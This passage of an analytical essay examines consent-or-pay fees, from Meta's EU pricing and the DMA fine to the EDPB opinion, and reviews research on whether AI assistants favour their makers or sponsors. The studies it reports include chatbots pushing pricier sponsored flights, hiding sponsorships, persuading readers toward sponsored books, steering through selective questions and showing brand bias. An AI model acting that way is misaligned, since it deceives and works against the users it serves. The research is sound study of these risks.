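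Her position at renewal is weaker if ten years of her documents open properly only in Foolscap. On Wertheimer's account, this doesn't turn an offer into a threat, since having no good alternative is only half the test. But it is then more plausible that the company owes her something beyond the contract, such as fair notice and a way to take her documents elsewhere. A company that withheld those and then charged her to opt out of the assistant would be exploiting a dependence it had created.

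The baseline approach cannot settle every dispute, because people who disagree about what users are owed will also disagree about which fees are coercive. Privacy is an especially hard case. If a person has a right not to be profiled without her consent, a fee to avoid profiling looks like a charge for something she already has. But she can keep both her data and her money by not using the service. The fee is a threat only if she also has some claim to the service, or to the terms she joined under.

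### The court's "appropriate fee"

In 2019, Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, barred Meta from combining users' data from different sources without their consent. Meta challenged the decision, and in July 2023 the Court of Justice held in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* that people must be able to refuse data uses that a social network doesn't need and still use the network. Meta therefore had to offer them an equivalent version without those uses, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". The court added that a company's dominant position does not in itself make consent invalid, but is an important factor.

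The court did not say what makes a fee necessary or appropriate. As the EDPB notes, the passage was not central to the ruling, and other language versions of the judgment use different terms, such as the French "le cas échéant" (roughly "where applicable"). Companies can reasonably read the passage as permission to charge something, but it is much weaker support for any particular price or for charging whenever they like.

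In its opinion, the EDPB concludes that large online platforms will mostly be unable to obtain valid consent if people can choose only between a fee and advertising based on their behaviour. It recommends a free third version with less intrusive advertising, for example based on the page someone is reading. Platforms have no duty to offer a free service, but a third version would make it easier for them to prove that consent was freely given. The paid version must be equivalent, and a rival's service doesn't count as the alternative.

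The board comes close to a baseline test when it discusses companies that attract users with a free service and later introduce a fee. It urges particular caution because these users joined expecting not to pay, and have since built up contacts, photographs and habits there that they can't easily move. Parents may also need the network to hear about their children's activities. The board therefore gives weight to both what users had before and their lack of alternatives, but it doesn't claim that they had a right to a free service for ever.

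The legal standard is easier to breach than the philosophical one. Under the GDPR, people must be able to refuse consent without "detriment", and losing touch with friends can be a detriment even if nobody has made a threat. So a fee that Wertheimer would call an offer rather than a threat can still leave consent legally invalid.

The board also does not adopt an economist's idea of an appropriate price. A fee equal to the revenue a company loses when someone refuses may be efficient, but it could still be high enough to push people into consenting. The board gives no figure in its opinion and instead asks companies to document why their fee leaves people a real choice. This duty is sensible but hard to check without a clearer standard.

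The opinion covers behavioural advertising by large platforms, so it does not directly decide whether Foolscap's maker could charge $2 to leave documents out of its training data. But Article 7 would apply to that fee if the company relied on consent. An authority would probably consider whether subscribers had joined before the fee existed and how hard it would be for them to leave.

### What Meta charges to remove advertising

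Meta introduced its fee in November 2023, four months after the judgment. Users of Facebook and Instagram in the EU could agree to personalised advertising or pay for a version without ads. Meta has since made two relevant changes to the terms.

| Starting date | Choices | Monthly price without ads, one account |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Personalised ads, or pay for none | €9.99 on the web, €12.99 in the mobile apps |
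| November 2024 | The same, plus free "less personalised" ads on a later screen | €5.99 on the web, €7.99 in the apps |
| January 2026 | The same three, but people who don't pay must pick a kind of advertising | €5.99 on the web, €7.99 in the apps |

Prices are higher in the apps because Apple and Google charge for payments there. Meta (2026), in its annual report on compliance with the Digital Markets Act, also lists monthly charges for additional accounts of €4 on the web and €5 in the apps. Someone with one Facebook and one Instagram account pays about €120 a year on the web or €156 in the apps. Adding a WhatsApp account costs another €3 or €4 a month.

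The less personalised option is free, but Mobile World Live reported that people who choose it see some advertisements they can't skip for a few seconds. The company can sell those seconds to advertisers, unlike the minutes a Foolscap subscriber might lose in the settings.

On 23 April 2025, the Commission fined Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act. Article 5(2) requires gatekeepers to get consent before combining personal data across their services, and to give people who refuse a less personalised but equivalent alternative. According to the European Commission's *Commission finds Apple and Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act* (2025), Meta had not offered that alternative. The decision covers only the original two-way choice, from March 2024, when the obligation took effect, to November 2024. The Commission was still assessing the newer version and had asked Meta for evidence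 of its effects, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines Apple and Meta for not complying with the DMA*.

The Commission's reasoning goes further than the data protection board's. Barczentewicz, in *How will the EU DMA “pay or consent” decision impact Meta’s business?*, explains that the Commission treated the fee as a condition of access, whereas the law allows only a loss of quality that results directly from not using the data. If Meta offers a free version that combines users' data, it can't charge for a version that doesn't. This rule comes from the Digital Markets Act and applies whether or not consent was valid under the GDPR. It bars a fee of any size, so cutting the price to €1 would not have helped.

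Meta appealed. Lamb (2025), one of Meta's senior lawyers, calls the decision "incorrect and unlawful" in *Why the Commission's Decision Undermines the Goals of the DMA* and accuses the Commission of ignoring the 2023 judgment. Meta is right that the court mentioned a fee, but the court was interpreting the GDPR and competition law before Article 5(2) applied, and lawmakers can forbid a few very large companies from doing something that data protection law would allow.

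In July 2025, after the fine, the Commission wrote to Meta to warn that the model needed more work, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Faces New EU Tech Antitrust Clash After €200 Million Fine* (2025). In December it acknowledged Meta's promise of a new choice screen. The Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025) describes this as the first time Meta's networks had offered such a choice, although the less personalised option had existed for a year.

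The design of the earlier screens may explain that odd claim. People who picked the free version in 2024 saw a message that they were "all set" before they reached the screen about less personalised ads. In *Users Still Stuck in the Mud* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC thinks it highly likely that the vast majority never got that far. Meta has since removed the message. In January 2026, the company began rolling out the new screens, which it planned to make impossible to dismiss starting in March.

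BEUC still criticises the 2026 version. The first screen asks whether people want to pay, and those who do never see the less personalised option. Those who don't pay read mostly about the benefits of personalised ads and the drawbacks of the alternative. BEUC also thinks the screen probably preselects the personalised option for people whom the older screens had put in it by default.

If Meta preselects an answer, it partly repeats the fault in *Planet49*. Meta's users have to confirm the answer on a screen that concerns only advertising, whereas the entrants in *Planet49* pressed a button to join a lottery. Meta's confirmation is therefore better evidence of consent, but many people will still press the button to get back to their photos. Meta could remove the doubt by leaving both options unselected.

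The dispute about the ad breaks is closer. BEUC argues that having less data doesn't force Meta to interrupt anyone, so the breaks are an unlawful loss of quality. Barczentewicz thinks the Commission left itself room to accept them. Less targeted ads presumably earn less, and Meta can recover some of the difference by making people watch them for longer. That is a commercial reason, and the Commission seems to interpret the law as allowing a loss of quality only for technical reasons.

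In March 2026, BEUC called for periodic fines where appropriate, and so did Check My Ads' *Open Letter DMA vs Meta* (2026), which two other campaign groups also signed. No such fine appears to have followed. Meta maintains that it goes beyond what the law requires. By its own timetable, it has not finished the change, and in January 2027 it plans to show a reminder that some users of the version with ads will not be able to dismiss.

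### How many people pay, and how many want tracking

Meta does not say how many Europeans pay its fee, even in the part of its compliance report that describes it. The best-known figures come from noyb, an Austrian privacy group that brings cases against such fees. Its November 2023 complaint against Meta cited the head of contentpass, which runs "consent or pay" systems for websites, as saying that 99.9% of visitors accepted tracking when the alternative cost €1.99 a month. The complaint contrasted this with surveys in which only 3% to 10% of people wanted companies to use their data for targeted advertising.

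Taken at face value, these figures mean that of 1,000 visitors, 999 accept tracking but only 30 to 100 want it, so roughly 900 or more would be agreeing to something they would rather not have. But both figures need caution, because the first concerns other websites, where a visitor can close the page and read the news elsewhere, and the second depends heavily on how a survey words the question. noyb also chose them to support a complaint.

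Even if the figures are accurate, they don't show that the 900 were coerced. Someone can dislike tracking, value avoiding it at 50 cents a month, and sensibly refuse to pay €1.99. Similarly, most people would say they don't want advertisements in a newspaper, but few would pay double for one without them. The gap does mean that a company can't cite a 99.9% consent rate as evidence that people like being tracked.

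A comparison between two free versions would be more useful because price wouldn't affect the choice. Meta has come close to running one since January 2026, and could publish how many people choose each kind of advertising. But the ad breaks and the wording of the screens would still affect the result, much as the layout of a cookie notice affects how many people accept. A clean test would interrupt users of both versions equally often and preselect neither.

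### Whether a fee only replaces lost income

Defenders of consent or pay argue that people already pay with their data, and that a fee only makes this payment visible. Facebook costs money to run, advertisers cover the cost, and personalised advertisements earn more than other kinds. A user who withdraws her data withdraws part of her payment, so the company may ask for cash instead. Barczentewicz, in *A First Take on the European Commission’s DMA Decision Against Meta*, argues that requiring a free alternative goes beyond both the text of the law and the court's guidance. Elsewhere, he objects that the Commission hardly considered the small European businesses that rely on targeted advertising to find customers.

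The argument is weakest where it treats personal data as payment. In October 2023, European data protection authorities decided that Meta could not justify its behavioural advertising by its contract with users or by its own legitimate interests. On that view, Meta had been taking data it had no right to take, and the revenue from that data is a poor measure of what users owe when they stop supplying it. The European Data Protection Board goes further and denies that personal data is a tradeable commodity. Defenders of the fee can answer that users still have no right to a free social network. That seems correct, and it means that Meta could lawfully charge everyone, but it doesn't follow that Meta may charge only the people who refuse tracking.

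The legal scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog raise a different objection in *The Pathologies of Digital Consent* (2019), which compares everyday online consent with a "gold standard" in which people know what they are agreeing to and agree voluntarily. They name three ways of falling short: unwitting consent, coerced consent, and consent by people who lack the capacity to give it. In their view, consent works best when companies rarely ask for it and people can easily imagine the possible harm and have reason to take the decision seriously.

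An embedded assistant tends to fail the first two. People get similar requests in their email, their phone and their word processor, and few can picture what might go wrong if a company trains a model on their letters. A fee can help with the third, since people may think harder about a decision that costs €5.99 than about a free one. But it could also have the opposite effect if people see a price and press the free button without wondering what the data is for.

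Defenders of the fee can fairly object that hardly any purchase meets a gold standard of consent. Rail passengers don't read the conditions of carriage, and nobody thinks their tickets are void. But passengers know roughly what they are buying, and regulators control much of the small print, whereas data that a company collects today may serve purposes nobody has thought of yet. Richards and Hartzog propose relying less on consent and more on duties that make companies worthy of trust.

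Daniel Solove, another American privacy scholar, thinks that privacy consent is fictitious most of the time, but he would keep it. He proposes that the law treat most of it as "murky consent", somewhere between full consent and none. Murky consent would give a company only weak, limited permission to use data, which regulators could overturn. The company would also owe its users certain duties, including to be loyal to them and not to defeat their reasonable expectations.

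Under Solove's approach, Foolscap could use the documents of people who chose the $8 plan to improve the assistant, but probably couldn't sell profiles of them to insurers, even if the terms mentioned it. A defender of the fee could object that this treats an adult who knowingly saved $2 as if she hadn't decided. It also leaves companies unsure which uses are allowed. The first objection has a good answer, because her decision still counts for the uses she could foresee. The uncertainty is a real drawback, but it falls on the companies, which wrote the terms and can make them clearer.

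Other scholars doubt that better consent forms can solve the problem. Lemley, in *Protecting Consumers in a Post-Consent World*, observes that privacy scholars are abandoning the "notice and consent" model in large numbers. Levinson and Pozen, in *Disconsents*, find similar trouble throughout American law and attribute it partly to a growing reliance on consent in a society with large inequalities of power and information. Corren suggests measuring the burden that consent decisions place on individuals, much as governments measure the burden of regulation on firms. She argues that when people have to make a great many of these decisions, firms are probably too powerful and regulators have probably done too little.

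The defence of the fee is weaker for assistants than for advertising. Meta loses income when a Facebook user refuses tracking and still has to serve her, whereas the company behind Foolscap may save money when a subscriber turns off the assistant. A charge for going without the assistant replaces lost income only if the company earned something from her use of it, such as data, template sales or a better figure to show investors. A company that relied on this defence would have to say which of these it lost. It couldn't use bundling to justify the charge, because bundling justifies at most a single price for everyone.

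### Invalid consent and a platform's loyalty are separate matters

A company can still be serving its users well when an authority finds their consent invalid, because the finding concerns how the company got permission. Suppose Foolscap's maker adds a tool that learns a dyslexic student's usual misspellings and corrects them. The tool costs the company money and earns it nothing, and she can remove it with one click. But a designer copied an old form, so the company collected her consent with a pre-ticked box. Under *Planet49*, that consent is invalid. The company may have to delete the data that made the corrections good, which would leave her worse off until the tool had relearned her misspellings.

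Conversely, a customer can validly consent to deal with a company that puts itself first, but her consent doesn't change the company's priorities. Suppose a new customer compares four good word processors and reads a clear page about Foolscap. She learns that it costs $8 with an assistant that recommends the company's own paid templates, or $14.50 without the assistant. She chooses the $8 plan, knowing that she can cancel whenever she likes. Her consent is informed, specific, free and revocable. Yet the $6.50 difference is what a company with no regard for its subscribers would charge in the earlier example, where each refusal cost it $3.

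The Commission's decision on Meta supports the first kind of conclusion, that users did not validly consent to Meta combining their data between March and November 2024. It is much weaker evidence of how Meta weighs their interests. The €5.99 fee could be above or below what Meta loses when someone stops seeing advertisements, and Meta doesn't publish that loss for individual users. The "all set" message is stronger evidence, because it kept people from learning about a free option that some of them would have preferred. But it may have been left over from the original two-way choice, when people really were finished after choosing. Meta could settle that by publishing how many people stopped at the message and when its staff first saw the number.

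## Tests of whether assistants favour the platform in what they say and do

Sticky terms are evidence about the company that sets them, and only indirectly about the model. Researchers can check the model more directly by asking it questions where the user's interests differ from a company's.

### Platform agents and agent advocates

*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) argues that commercial incentives are likely to produce "platform agents", which are AI agents that a platform company controls and designs to act in its own interests. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks, such as shopping or answering email, with little supervision. An "agent advocate" would act only for its user. It might run on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud, so that the user could see and control what it did with their data.

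They give four reasons to expect platform agents by default. New technologies tend to reflect the economy they emerge from, and platforms dominate the digital economy. Platforms already have users, whose work supplies data for improving the agents. Platforms have also spent billions on AI and want a return. Finally, rivals that could build something different often hope to become platforms themselves, and incumbents may buy or undercut the rest. The advantage of having existing users is especially clear with embedded assistants, since Foolscap's maker doesn't have to persuade anyone to install its assistant.

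One objection is that platform agents may never matter much, because they could remain unreliable or shops and news sites could block them. This has become less convincing. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) cites an estimate that about 23% of American consumers made an AI-assisted purchase in December 2025. A better objection is that people may prefer platform agents for their convenience. Kapoor and colleagues reply that agents lie on a spectrum and that developers should move them as far towards the user's side as they safely can.

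Critics could also doubt that agent advocates are feasible. Nobody knows how to make an agent reliably loyal, earlier attempts to decentralise the internet often failed, and a company that starts with a loyal agent might change course when it needs money. Kapoor and colleagues answer that agents could weaken platforms' control in ways earlier software couldn't, for example by combining several social networks into one feed. They also propose public computing power, open models and rules against blocking outside agents. These measures address resistance from platforms better than the risk that a loyal company later changes course. Running an open model on their own devices would protect users from that risk, but Kapoor and colleagues expect this to be technically infeasible for some time.

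A third objection is that agent advocates would do nothing about fraud, job losses or collusion between agents. Kapoor and colleagues accept this and say that advocates are meant only to prevent harms caused by platform agents.

The argument predicts what companies will want, not how today's assistants behave. It also applies to assistants that are easy to remove, because a company can profit from steering the users who stay even if it doesn't make leaving hard.

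### The duty of loyalty

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, the principal, under the principal's control. The agent owes the principal a duty of loyalty. For example, an agent who has $10,000 to buy 100 widgets and finds them for $9,000 may not keep the difference (Riedl and Desai, 2025, *AI Agents and the Law*).

They then imagine an AI agent that has to buy a product for less than $500. It finds the product at $425 and $450, and chooses the more expensive one because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. The user gets what she asked for within her budget, and may never learn that she lost $25. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty.

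A company could arrange this through the system prompt, a set of instructions it adds to each conversation that users don't normally see. In February 2025, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour, the Model Spec, ranked the platform's instructions first, then the developer's, then the user's.

An assistant can favour certain sellers without being disloyal. Riedl and Desai note that the Model Spec includes an assistant that represents a seller and declines to discuss a competitor's product. Most people would expect this of a shop's own assistant. The same conduct is much worse in an assistant whose maker says it acts for the customer, as Microsoft, Google and Meta say of theirs. But software can't pay damages or go to prison, and Riedl and Desai consider it unresolved whether the company would be liable instead.

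In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) doubts that AI agents show users the "single-minded loyalty" that the law expects of human agents, since profit-making companies develop the most advanced AI agents. The usual remedies may not help, because the threat of losing money that deters a dishonest broker gives software no reason to behave differently. Translating the duty of loyalty into instructions is also hard, because somebody has to specify what serves the user in situations nobody foresaw. Kolt discusses a presumption of disloyalty, under which an agent would have to explain how its actions had helped the user.

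Kolt also points out that AI agents often fail through incompetence. An agent that pays $450 may have overlooked the $425 offer. Repeated tests can distinguish incompetence from favouritism, because honest mistakes should help the company's partners about as often as they help other sellers.

### Whether models favour their makers

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) looked for dark patterns in chatbots' replies by sending 660 prompts to 14 models and using three models to judge the results. One pattern, "brand bias", meant making the chatbot's own company or products seem better than they otherwise would. It appeared in 29% of replies to the prompts on that subject, from 1% for Mistral 7B to 64% for GPT-4.

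The average for "user retention" was 77%. This category measured whether chatbots tried to create a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what they were, not whether they obstructed people who tried to leave. Kran and colleagues wrote the prompts to provoke bad behaviour, so the figures do not measure how often it occurs in ordinary use. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and companies have since replaced them.

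When a chatbot ranks its maker's product first, it may be biased, or the product may be the best. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, largely avoid this ambiguity by comparing how models discuss bad news about their own makers and about other companies. In a preregistered experiment, they gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories, using 25 different prompts, and scored how favourable the replies were.

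Finke and Casper found that models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were easier on their own makers (p < 0.00001), but found no such evidence for models from Alibaba, Meta or Google. The estimate for xAI was 0.15 on a scale where 0 is impartial and 1 would mean that a model always defended its maker and always condemned everyone else. No usable model could get close to 1, so 0.15 is a larger bias than it looks, but a person would still be unlikely to notice it in a single conversation.

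The experiment can't show whether the companies intended this bias. Finke and Casper consider three possibilities: developers trained it in deliberately, they caused it by accident, or it emerged without any such choice.

Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, offer some support for the innocent explanations. They asked models to match chatbots' names with pleasant and unpleasant words. On the public ChatGPT website, GPT-4o favoured its own name over Claude in 90% of the matches and over Gemini in 98%. When they used the model through OpenAI's API, the connection for software developers, the figures were 51% and 53%, and the preference disappeared.

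The API version apparently had no information about which model it was. When the researchers added a line telling it that it was ChatGPT, the preference returned. When the line named Gemini or Claude instead, it favoured that name almost every time. A company might therefore bias an assistant by telling it its name, without asking for favourable treatment. Matching words is very different from giving advice, but Lehr and colleagues also found self-preference when models evaluated job candidates and AI technologies.

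This makes it difficult to apply the other studies to embedded assistants. Finke and Casper also used an API, so their results may not match what people see in the companies' own apps. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) measured how different the two can be by asking for product advice through the ChatGPT and Gemini websites and sending the same questions to the APIs less than a second later. On average, the website and API answers shared only 12% of their source websites for ChatGPT and 15% for Gemini. The study did not test whether either version favoured its maker.

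### When a company asks for sponsored recommendations

An unbiased model might still follow a company's instructions to favour a sponsor. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models in the role of a flight-booking assistant. The system prompt encouraged the models to favour certain airlines but did not require it. They had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar one that cost about half as much.

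Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor.

Wu and colleagues also estimated how the models weighed the two sides. They described an assistant's goal as

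U = β·U_user + γ·U_company,

where U_user falls as the ticket takes up more of the user's wealth, and U_company rises with the airline's commission. The ratio β/γ plays the same part for the model as the alignment weight, μ, does for the company. A separate term captured any fixed leaning towards the sponsored flight. Most models responded to the user's finances, but their response to the size of the commission was inconsistent. They seem to have followed the suggestion to promote sponsors without working out how much the company would gain, although models that nearly always chose the sponsor had little room to respond to a higher commission.

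In a second experiment, the user asked to book a particular flight that was not sponsored, and every model sometimes mentioned a sponsored alternative. The researchers detected no false statements about the flights. But when models mentioned the alternative, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average, which would be concealing a conflict of interest if a lawyer or broker did it.

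Simply telling the models to act only in the customer's interest did not always work. Most then recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini generally recommended it more often, sometimes in over 90% of cases.

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests on ten open models and two older OpenAI models. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time, but only 1% of the time when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table. The same request cut the rate for the two OpenAI models from 53% to zero. Asking for a table is easy for users who know it helps, but those who don't suspect a bias have no reason to do it, so the remedy, like a hard-to-find off switch, mainly helps the users who were least likely to be misled.

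The table would not help with every kind of sponsor. When a user described financial distress and the system prompt promoted payday lenders, the two OpenAI models mentioned such a lender in all 200 trials. The replication also showed that these measurements are easily distorted. In its first attempt, a limit on the length of the judging model's output made the rate of sponsored recommendations look like 4.7%.

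In all of these tests, the instructions to promote sponsors came from the researchers. The results show that a company could use a mild hint to make many models work against users, but not that any company has done so.

### How well sponsored advice works on people

Salvi and colleagues tested the effect of such instructions. In two preregistered experiments, 2,012 people who often read e-books chose one to keep from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so random choices would have been sponsored about 20% of the time. The chatbot ran on one of five leading models.

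| How the sponsored books were promoted | People who chose one | Score for identifying them |
|---|---|---|
| Near the top of ordinary search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in a chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| By a chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| By a persuading chatbot, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| By a chatbot with instructions to persuade subtly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

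The score is the average share of correct answers when people named the books they thought the system had promoted. Anyone who noticed nothing scored zero. Labelling the sponsored books and warning people in advance made no statistically significant difference to how many people chose a sponsored book. Similarly, in Steffel and colleagues' experiments on defaults, disclosure changed people's opinions more than their choices.

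The persuaded participants were about as willing as the others to keep their book instead of taking a dollar. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by only about five percentage points. The chatbots may have found them books they liked, or they may have stood by their choices simply because they had made them. A random e-book is also unlikely to be much worse than the one a person would have chosen alone, whereas a poorly chosen loan or annual subscription could do more damage.

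A platform might be able to favour a sponsor through the questions its assistant asks, while still giving honest recommendations. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) uses simulated shoppers to study this. Suppose Foolscap's paid templates look better than the free ones but are harder to edit. The assistant could ask a subscriber how much she cares about appearance, never ask about editing, and then give an honest recommendation based on her answer. An auditor who checked only whether the recommendation matched the conversation would find nothing wrong.

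### What companies promise about advertising

Advertising gives companies a direct reason to influence an assistant's answers. In May 2025, Google extended ads to the desktop version of AI Overviews, the AI summaries above its search results. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026 and expanded them to 31 European markets in August. According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, ads are most likely to appear when people ask for product recommendations.

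OpenAI's policy is to keep advertisements separate from answers. Goodie, a marketing company, reports that sponsored placements appear below ChatGPT's answer, and that OpenAI's head of advertising describes the principles as "answer independence, privacy, and user control". The Model Spec goes further and forbids the assistant from steering users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own", including through selective emphasis or by omitting relevant facts.

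Anthropic states in its constitution for Claude that it does not want Claude to privilege Anthropic's interests when deciding how to help users. Finke and Casper found no public statements from Google or Meta about conflicts of interest in their models. In Finke and Casper's experiment, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models treated their own makers more leniently, while Google's and Meta's showed no sign of this, so having a policy did not guarantee impartiality.

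The book experiment suggests that answer independence is the promise that matters most. Putting sponsored books first barely changed what people chose, while letting the chatbot argue for them nearly tripled the share who picked one. Outsiders could test the promise by asking the same questions many times in accounts with and without advertisements, and checking whether advertisers' products appear more often in the answers. They would need to repeat the questions because ChatGPT and Gemini often change their recommendations when asked again.

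Platforms have favoured themselves in recommendations before. *Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2021 audit that found Amazon's recommendation systems favoured its own brands over comparable products from other sellers. The paper adds that outside audits are limited when the platform decides what researchers can see.

### Whether assistants that are hard to remove steer people more

None of these studies compares assistants by how easily people can remove them, but Finke and Casper's results allow a rough comparison, which goes against inferring favouritism from sticky terms. Meta's and Google's models showed no favouritism, even though people could not remove Meta's assistant from WhatsApp and removing Gemini completely from Gmail disables other functions. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic did show favouritism, although people mostly use them through chatbots that they seek out and can stop using.

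That is too little evidence to conclude that the relationship is reversed. The sample included only seven companies, and how a model discusses its maker's scandals may not predict whether it recommends its maker's products. Microsoft, whose terms have attracted the most regulatory attention, was excluded because too few of its own models were available.

The same results supply a possible example of each way the inference can fail. One is Meta AI in WhatsApp, which may be an honest assistant offered on bad terms, because Meta's models treated Meta no more favourably than other companies. The example is incomplete because the researchers tested the underlying models, not the assistant in WhatsApp, which might behave differently if asked to recommend a messaging app.

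Claude may be an example of an assistant that steers people even though they can easily give it up. In one test, Claude Opus 4.7 read a customer's account of waiting more than a month for Anthropic to resolve a billing problem, and advised, "Keep your subscription." That might be sensible advice, and Finke and Casper selected the example because it was unusually favourable to Anthropic. The better evidence is that Anthropic's models were consistently more lenient towards Anthropic than towards others. Leniency is a mild form of steering, but in this example it bore on whether a customer should leave.

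A proper comparison would start with perhaps a dozen embedded assistants. One group of researchers would score how much money, time and functionality people lose by removing each one. A second group, unaware of those scores, would use new accounts in the actual products to ask for advice on matters where the company had a stake. They would also ask matching questions where only another company had a stake, to account for assistants that are too positive in general.

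Several things could produce a misleading result:

- **The model's maker.** Microsoft built Copilot largely on OpenAI's models, so a bias in its answers could come from either company.
- **The business.** A company with a shop, an advertising network and an office program has more to promote than a small developer, and more features to tie the assistant to. Its assistant could be both sticky and biased for that reason, even if the company were no more selfish.
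- **Quality.** Google might recommend Google Maps because it is the best map for the purpose. Independent ratings of the products would help.
- **The law.** Google's defaults differ by region, probably for legal reasons. If Gemini gave the same advice everywhere, that would suggest that Google sets its terms and its answers separately, but it would not show whether companies with worse terms generally have more biased assistants.

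A dozen products would also reveal only a strong relationship, because the correlation between the two scores would have to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Companies could produce much better evidence by randomly varying the terms for their own users, but this would show whether the terms affect behaviour, not whether the terms and the behaviour reflect the same priorities.

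A simpler test is to ask an embedded assistant how to get rid of it. In early 2025, a subscriber could have asked Copilot in Word whether Microsoft offered a cheaper plan without Copilot. An answer that explained the Classic plan would have served her better than Microsoft's renewal emails did. If Copilot omitted the plan, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model's training data might predate the plan. Researchers could check for this by asking the same assistant about a rival's cheaper plan launched at the same time.
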